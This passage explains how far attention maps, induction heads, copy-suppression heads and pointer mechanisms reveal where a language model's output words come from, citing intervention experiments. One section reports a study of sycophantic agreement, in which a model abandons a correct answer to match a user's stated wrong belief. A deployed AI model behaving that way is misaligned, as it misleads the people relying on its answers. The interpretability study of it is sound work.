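Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue against using attention as an explanation. They point out that most people who do so are developers who want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction. Saliency methods are designed to measure this. Some use gradients, some pass a relevance score backwards through the network, and others delete an input and measure the effect.

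Saliency methods generally cover the whole calculation from the input words to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where each vector may already contain content from other words. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers judge attention by its agreement with gradients when they could use the gradients directly. Using attention instead saves little computation, because a gradient needs only one extra backward pass through the model.

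They accept that studying what attention does is still worthwhile, and that attention may suit other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster. They also acknowledge that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that a list of important words can't fully explain a complex model.

Experiments comparing attention with gradients have given mixed results. Xu and Durrett's results support gradients, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that attention from one translation model beat every gradient method they tried. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also beat gradients, but only with learned coefficients and against a simple gradient method that measures how sensitive the output is to each word. Bastings and Filippova distinguish this sensitivity from saliency, which also uses the word's vector. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that theory has not settled the debate.

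A stronger reply for copy models is that gradients can miss copying altogether. Suppose the attention scores and the gate depend only on the column headers. A small change to the vector for "21" then has no effect on the copy route, so the gradient through that route is zero. But replacing 21 with 35 changes the copied word, because the model looks up the word in the cell rather than computing it from the vector. When the gate is open, the copy distribution is better evidence than a gradient of where the word came from. Bastings and Filippova have the better argument on the wider question of which cells influenced the choice, and replacing a cell tests its influence directly.

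### When edits mislead

**Unnatural inputs.** Training data rarely includes tables with missing or nonsensical cells, so a drop in probability may come from the strangeness of the input rather than the loss of the cell. Consistent with this, Bhandari and colleagues found that models gave the new answer more often when it was plausible than when it was a random string. A replacement should therefore be of the same type as the original and fit the rest of the row. For deletions, *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends blocking attention to the input or using a special mask token. It also finds that models handle missing inputs much better if their training included some.

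When two cells state the same fact, as with the two 21s, deleting one may have little effect. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) handles this by grouping equivalent evidence and removing each group as a whole. Removing a group shows whether it mattered, but not which cell in it the model used.

Another remedy is the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a cell over the possible combinations of other cells. Applied to just the goals and age cells, it assigns 2.25 of their joint score of 4.27 to goals and 2.02 to age, whereas leave-one-out scores them 0.28 and 0.04. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) also warns that leave-one-out is faster but less robust when a text contains duplicated evidence. The Shapley value still doesn't show where the word came from in the original run, in which the goals cell supplied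 0.512 of the probability and the age cell only 0.192.

**Facts already in the model.** Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, trained language models on cybersecurity documents, then gave them passages from those documents and passages they had not seen. Of the four passage-scoring methods tested, the three that measure changes in the probability of the response tended to give lower scores after the training, because the models relied less on the passages. No method's scores reliably showed whether a passage's content was already in the model. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

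Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure, since a passage can support an answer the model already knew. That is a reasonable standard for citations, and *TraceBack* (2026) similarly looks for the smallest set of table cells that supports an answer. But a low score may be correct if the question is whether the word depended on the cell.

Replacing the value is more informative than deleting it in such cases, because the table and the model's memory then give different answers. Suppose the gate is 0.6, the goals cell has a weight of 0.9, and the vocabulary route gives "21" a probability of 0.9. If the goals cell is deleted and the gate closes, the model still prints "21". If the cell holds 35 instead and nothing else changes, "35" gets 0.54 from copying and "21" gets 0.36 from the vocabulary, so the model prints "35".

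After a cell is edited, the model's attention weights may differ from those in the original map. Bhandari and colleagues rearranged rows and columns and measured how much the spread of attention changed in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The kinds of rearrangement that changed it most also tended to reduce accuracy most, with a correlation of 0.90, though the study compared only a handful of kinds.

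If the program still prints "21" after the goals cell changes to 35, it may have ignored that cell in both runs, or it may have copied from the cell originally and then shifted its attention to the age cell. Comparing the attention maps from the two runs may reveal such a shift. Anyone with access to the model can also repeat the edited run with the attention weights and gate fixed at their original values. If the program then prints "35", the original weights were enough to copy from the goals cell, and the program printed "21" after the ordinary edit only because the attention or the gate had changed.

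## Can attention maps show copying in transformer language models?

Most current language models have no copy gate or pointer. They choose every token from one fixed vocabulary, yet they can repeat a name or number from a prompt exactly. Ordinary attention heads do much of this copying. An attention map shows which tokens one of these heads attends to, but not what the head does with the information from them.

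### Looking and writing

A transformer language model keeps a vector for each token of the text, and its attention heads and other components update these vectors layer by layer. After the last layer, the model compares the current token's vector with a stored vector u_w for each token w in its vocabulary. This gives the logit of w, a score that a softmax turns into a probability.

Each head has two sets of parameters. One set computes the attention weights a_i, which determine where the head looks. The other determines what it writes, by multiplying the vector x_i at each position by a matrix M. Apart from a final rescaling, the head's direct effect on the logit of w is

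effect on w = Σ_i a_i · (u_w · M x_i)

Researchers call the looking part the QK circuit, for query and key, and the writing part the OV circuit, for output and value. An attention map plots only a_i, not the number in brackets, which can be positive, negative or close to zero.

Suppose a head gives the token "21" an attention weight of 0.9 and everything else almost nothing. The head changes the logit of "21" by this weight times a number that the attention map doesn't show. If that number is 2, the logit rises by 1.8, which makes "21" about six times as likely relative to any token whose logit stays the same. If the number is −2, that relative probability falls to about a sixth of what it was. The map is identical in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the head makes "21" more or less likely. This ambiguity doesn't arise in a copy mechanism, because the weight on a cell is part of the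 probability of the cell's word and can't be negative.

### Induction heads

The best-known copying heads are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a text contains "Ilieva scored 21 goals" and later repeats "Ilieva scored". At the second "scored", an induction head attends to "21", the token that followed the first "scored", and raises the logit for "21".

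To find the right token, the induction head depends on a "previous-token head" in an earlier layer, which adds information about each token to the vector at the next position. The vector at "21" therefore also records that "scored" came before it, and the induction head attends to "21" because of that record. Information that moves to a neighbouring position can make the labels on an attention map misleading, but here it leads the head to the correct token.

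Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two conditions. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which they call prefix matching, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to, which they call copying. They tested heads on repeated sequences of 25 random tokens, where a model can't use grammar or facts to predict the next token.

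Each condition has its own score. The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the correct positions in such a sequence, and an ideal head scores 1. The copying score is calculated from the head's parameters (*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, 2024). It is positive if the head tends to raise the logits of the tokens it attends to, and an ideal head again scores 1.

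Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, argue that the prefix-matching score alone is enough to identify induction heads. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads had a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or higher, and some reached 0.98. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes the same view, citing an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in order of copying score, starting with the lowest. The model's total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals. This suggests that nearly all heads copy to some extent, so a high copying score doesn't single out induction heads.

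Prefix matching is a reasonable way to choose candidate heads. It is a weaker reason to skip the second measurement when deciding whether a particular head copied a particular word. If most heads copy, a head that matches prefixes probably does too, but some heads do the opposite.

### Heads that attend to a word and suppress it

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. One group of attention heads detects the repeated name and steers attention away from it. Another group, the Name Mover Heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

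Wang, Variengien and colleagues also found Negative Name Mover Heads, which write in the opposite direction and make the model less confident in its answer. They speculated that these heads hedge the prediction, which would reduce the model's loss when it is wrong. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a similar head in GPT-2 Medium, which lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to.

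*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what one of these heads in GPT-2 Small does in ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict that "love" will come next, because it has just occurred. The head detects this prediction, attends to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

They checked the looking and the writing separately:

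- **Looking:** in a simplified test on the head's parameters, a prediction of one token made the head favour that same token over all others for 95.72% of the vocabulary.
- **Writing:** in a matching test, 84.70% of tokens were among the ten that the head suppressed most when it attended to them. In real text, where the head's attention to a token was large, this was true in 78.24% of cases.

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except suppress tokens the model was already predicting, and this preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output. The simplified tests don't fully match how the head works in real text, and the researchers don't explain exactly when the head suppresses tokens. But the result on real text is enough to rule out reading this head's attention map as a record of copying.

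The map would be especially misleading because the head attends where a copying head would, to a word in the text that the model is about to repeat. If the model prints "war", a reader may notice that the dark square at "love" doesn't match. Sometimes, though, the suppression is too weak to change the output. If the head lowers the logit of "love" from 6 to 5 and "war" has 4.5, the model still prints "love". The map then shows a dark square at the printed word, even though the head made that word less likely.

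Averaging attention maps over heads doesn't show whether the model is copying a token. If two heads each give "love" a weight of 0.8, but one raises its logit by 1 and the other lowers it by 1, their direct effects cancel out, while the average map still shows 0.8.

A head's parameters can reveal whether it copies a token or suppresses it. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) presents a method that doesn't use attention maps. The method classified all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small as copying names and both negative heads as suppressing them. It also found that each of these heads can carry out many other operations. Judging whether a head copied or suppressed a particular name requires both the parameters, which show what the head would write if it attended to that name, and the attention map, which shows whether it did.

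### Heads that pass information on

A head can also use a word without directly raising or lowering that word's logit. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until the user says something like "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads in the earlier layers carry this opinion to the last position of the prompt. Replacing the vector at that position with the one from a run without the opinion begins to restore the original answer at around layer 12.

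The letter itself becomes readable from that vector only at layer 17 and beyond, where other heads retrieve the answer. The earlier heads therefore influence the choice of "B" through later parts of the model. Switching off a small set of these earlier heads removed most of the false agreement and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions. Neither a test of direct effects on the logits nor a search for copying heads would have revealed their role.

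### Replacing only what the head reads

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used an intervention that separates where a model attends from what it writes. They studied the "Mary and John" task in Pythia, a family of language models saved at many points during training. Early in training, these models favor the repeated name. At its worst point, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name only 31.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two names.

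They first found a set of heads that contributed to the error. Replacing these heads' outputs with an average over prompts without a repeated name improved the model's preference for the correct name. This showed that the heads had weakened that preference, but not that they copied "John", since they might have increased the model's preference for "John" for some reason unrelated to the name's appearance in the prompt.

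So Dahiya and Blondin ran a second prompt with the other name at the position of the first "John". They took the heads' value vectors at that position, which hold the content the heads read there, and put them into the original run. They left the original prompt and the heads' queries and keys unchanged, so in these heads the attention to that position stayed the same while the content changed.

The heads' contribution moved away from the original name and towards the new one in all four models tested. To measure the benefit, Dahiya and Blondin subtracted the higher of the logits for the repeated name and an unrelated name from the logit for the correct name. This margin rose by 0.21 to 0.97.

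This is strong evidence of copying, because a head that favoured "John" regardless of its input would still have favoured it after the substitution. However, the evidence applies to the heads as a group, and some of them may have contributed nothing.

The same models later developed a head that suppresses the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin traced its attention to the second mention of that name and its direct effect on the name's logit:

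| Model and stage of training | Attention to the repeated name | Direct effect on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 160M, worst point | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 160M, 1,000 steps later | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 160M, end | 0.934 | −6.22 |
| 410M, worst point | 0.062 | −0.005 |
| 410M, next measured version | 0.722 | −0.25 |
| 410M, end | 0.336 | −2.10 |

In the 160M model, attention rose by a tenth between the second and third measurements, while suppression became almost five times as strong. In the 410M model, attention fell by more than half, while suppression became about eight times as strong. Some of the increase in suppression may come from changes in the overall scale of the model's vectors during training. Even so, a reader comparing two maps of the 410M model would conclude that the repeated name had less effect on this head at the end of training, even though the head was suppressing it far more.

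### Do attention scores identify the heads that matter?

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced induction heads back to the training data that produced them. They estimated how much each training example strengthened a chosen head, then retrained small Pythia models with the most influential examples either duplicated or removed. Duplicating these examples made the head develop sooner, and removing them delayed it. Duplicating or removing random examples had little effect.

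The estimate requires a measure of the head's strength. The main measure was the head's direct effect on the logit of the token it should copy. A second measure was based only on where the head attends. Examples chosen with the second measure had a weaker effect on the head's development, so the data that teaches a head to attend to the right place partly differs from the data that teaches it to copy.

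Another experiment by Chen, Luo and Pan supports using attention scores as evidence of copying. They gave a 14-million-parameter model three random tokens, then some other text, then the first two tokens again, and measured how far the logit of the third token fell when they switched off one induction head. This drop increased during training along with the head's attention score, and both responded in the same way when the researchers added or removed influential examples. The attention score was therefore a good guide to when this head learned to copy. But they had chosen the strongest induction head in the model, so the agreement doesn't show that an unfamiliar head with a high score also copies.

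Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether models rely on the heads that look most like induction heads. They trained some models on ordinary text and others on ordinary text mixed with short copying exercises, each with 20 random tokens followed by the same 20. In the two smaller sizes, models trained with these exercises developed induction heads two or three layers earlier than the others.

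They then switched off either the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores or the same number of random heads. The table shows how much this changed the average score on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, after the model had seen ten examples.

| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads off | Ordinary text: random heads off | With exercises: induction heads off | With exercises: random heads off |
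|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Models trained with the exercises depended less on their induction heads at every size. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produced several heads that could stand in for each other, so losing some of them did less harm.

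The figures are noisy, since switching off random heads improved one small model by 17%. In the largest size, the models trained on ordinary text had earlier and more widespread induction activity and also depended on it more. The results show that an induction score is an unreliable guide to how much a model needs a head. They don't show that the less important heads failed to copy, since a head can copy a word that the model would have produced without it.

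When McDougall and colleagues switched off the three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small, later heads made up for part of the loss. The negative heads had less to suppress, so they stopped pushing the correct name down, and this accounted for 39% of the compensation. Some backup heads also began to promote the name. Measuring a head's importance by removing it can therefore underestimate that importance.

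### When two copying routes compete

Even a head that does copy may be copying something other than the word the model outputs. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole concepts. Concept heads attend to the end of a multi-token word and pass on its meaning, which is useful for tasks such as translation.

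Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, found that the two kinds compete. In one of their examples, a technician is "he" in the first sentence, a customer is "she" in the second, and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician in the third. One route retrieves the technician together with his pronoun, while the other wrongly repeats the most recent pronoun, "she".

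Trinley and colleagues identified the heads by their effects rather than their attention. They transferred each head's output from one prompt to another whose first two sentences were in the opposite order, and measured how the probability of a pronoun changed. Switching off 11 concept-copying heads in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model reduced its accuracy from 94% to 16%. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, switching off one token-copying head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%.

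Each test of a route used only 50 examples, and the results varied widely between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the concept-copying heads did no more damage than switching off random ones. Still, the Qwen result shows that copying heads can work against the correct answer. If one head copies "he", another copies "she", and the model prints "he", the maps of both heads show genuine copying, but only the first head's copying accounts for the output.

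### An explicit pointer in a modern language model

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, put a pointer back into transformer language models. Their models have up to 1.7 billion parameters and mix a vocabulary route and a copy route as older copy models do, adding up the weights of all positions that hold the same token. The weights come from a separate pointer that looks back over the whole context. The copy gate, here called λ, has two components:

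λ = c · (1 − s)

The number c is the probability that the model gives to a special copy token, which is in its vocabulary but is never printed. The number s is the share of the pointer's attention that goes to a "sink", an extra option that matches no word in the text. If c is high but the context contains nothing suitable to copy, the pointer can attend to the sink, and the model uses the vocabulary route instead.

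As with any copy mechanism, the pointer's attention weight on a position is the probability of copying the token there. The token label on its attention map is therefore correct whatever the vector at that position contains.

But the weights still need the same corrections as in older copy models. Suppose the footballer's row is in the context, each entry is one token, and the pointer gives 0.5 to the goals, 0.3 to the age and 0.2 to the season. Let c be 0.9, and let the vocabulary route give "21" a probability of 0.3. The table compares two values of the sink.

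| | Sink at 0.5 | Sink at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer weight on goals (21) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pointer weight on age (21) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| λ | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Probability of "21" | 0.525 | 0.323 |
| Share from the goals entry | 43% | 7% |
| Share from the age entry | 26% | 4% |
| Share from the vocabulary | 31% | 89% |

The pointer weights are the same in both columns because Godey and Artzi define them over the context alone, after leaving out the sink. A map of these weights would look the same whether copying supplied two thirds of the probability or a tenth. Giving the sink its own column in the map would help, since the weights on the words would shrink as the sink's grew, but the map would still leave out c.

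Words that a model could either copy from the context or generate from its vocabulary are also far more common in transformer language models than in early table-to-text models. Godey and Artzi report that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training dataset, already appear earlier in their 4,000-token context. All of these tokens are also in the vocabulary.

The vocabulary share is also harder to interpret. The rest of the model is an ordinary transformer, and its induction heads can copy "21" by raising its logit in the vocabulary route. A vocabulary share of 89% therefore means only that the pointer supplied the other 11%.

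Training doesn't fix how the two routes divide the work either, since, as in See and colleagues' summariser, there are no labels for copying.

### Fewer induction heads, better copying

Godey and Artzi tested copying with random token sequences that each appeared twice. Their copy-paste models that used full attention, alone or mixed with layers limited to nearby tokens, predicted the second half almost perfectly at every length. Ordinary models got worse as the distance between the two copies grew. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention did worse than a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

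They also counted induction heads, defined as heads whose average attention to the correct position was above 0.3. With sequences of 128 tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter copy-paste models had 4 such heads, while the ordinary models, which were worse at copying, had 13 to 15.

This makes the number of heads a poor measure of how well a model copies, at least when comparing different designs. The count leaves out the pointer, which Godey and Artzi believe has taken over much of the copying. It also depends on the threshold, since a model with ten heads at 0.29 would have a count of zero. Because the count uses attention alone, it may include heads that attend to the right token without making the model more likely to output it. The count may still be useful for tracking one model during training, because the design stays the same.

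The count doesn't prove that the pointer took over, though that is plausible. A direct test would be to set λ to zero in a trained model and see whether it can still repeat the sequence. If it can, the four remaining heads are enough, and the pointer is a second way of doing the same thing. Most of the models' general improvement also seems to come from the pointer's effect on the rest of the model during training, since most of it disappeared when Godey and Artzi stopped the pointer's training signal from reaching the rest of the model.

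In one version of the model, each attention layer can attend to tokens at most 256 positions back, but in long documents the pointer copies tokens from more than 2,000 positions back. An ordinary attention map of any single head would therefore omit such a token at the step where the model copies it.

### How to test a single head

Dahiya and Blondin's swap can be adapted to test whether one particular head copies. Take a prompt that contains "Ilieva scored 21 goals" and ends with "Ilieva scored", and a head that attends to "21" at the last step. Much as in the test that swapped encoder vectors, the experimenter replaces only the content at that position, here with the head's value vector from a run in which 35 stands in place of 21. The direct effect of the head on the logits of "21" and "35", before and after the swap, shows what it does:

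| Before the swap | After the swap | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
| Raises "21" | Raises "35" instead | Copies the number |
| Lowers "21" | Lowers "35" instead | Suppresses the number |
| Raises "21" | Still raises "21" | Promotes "21" without reading it from this position |
| Affects neither number | Affects neither, but its output changes | Passes on information that later parts of the model may use |

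One pair of numbers could give a misleading result by chance, so the experimenter should repeat the swap with many values. Swapping the vector at a position that gets almost no attention is a useful control, because it should change very little.

To test separately whether the model needed the head, the experimenter can replace the head's whole output with its average over other prompts, first letting the later heads respond and then holding them at their original outputs. If the model stops printing "21" only when the later heads are held fixed, the head was helping to produce "21", and later heads made up for its loss in the first trial.
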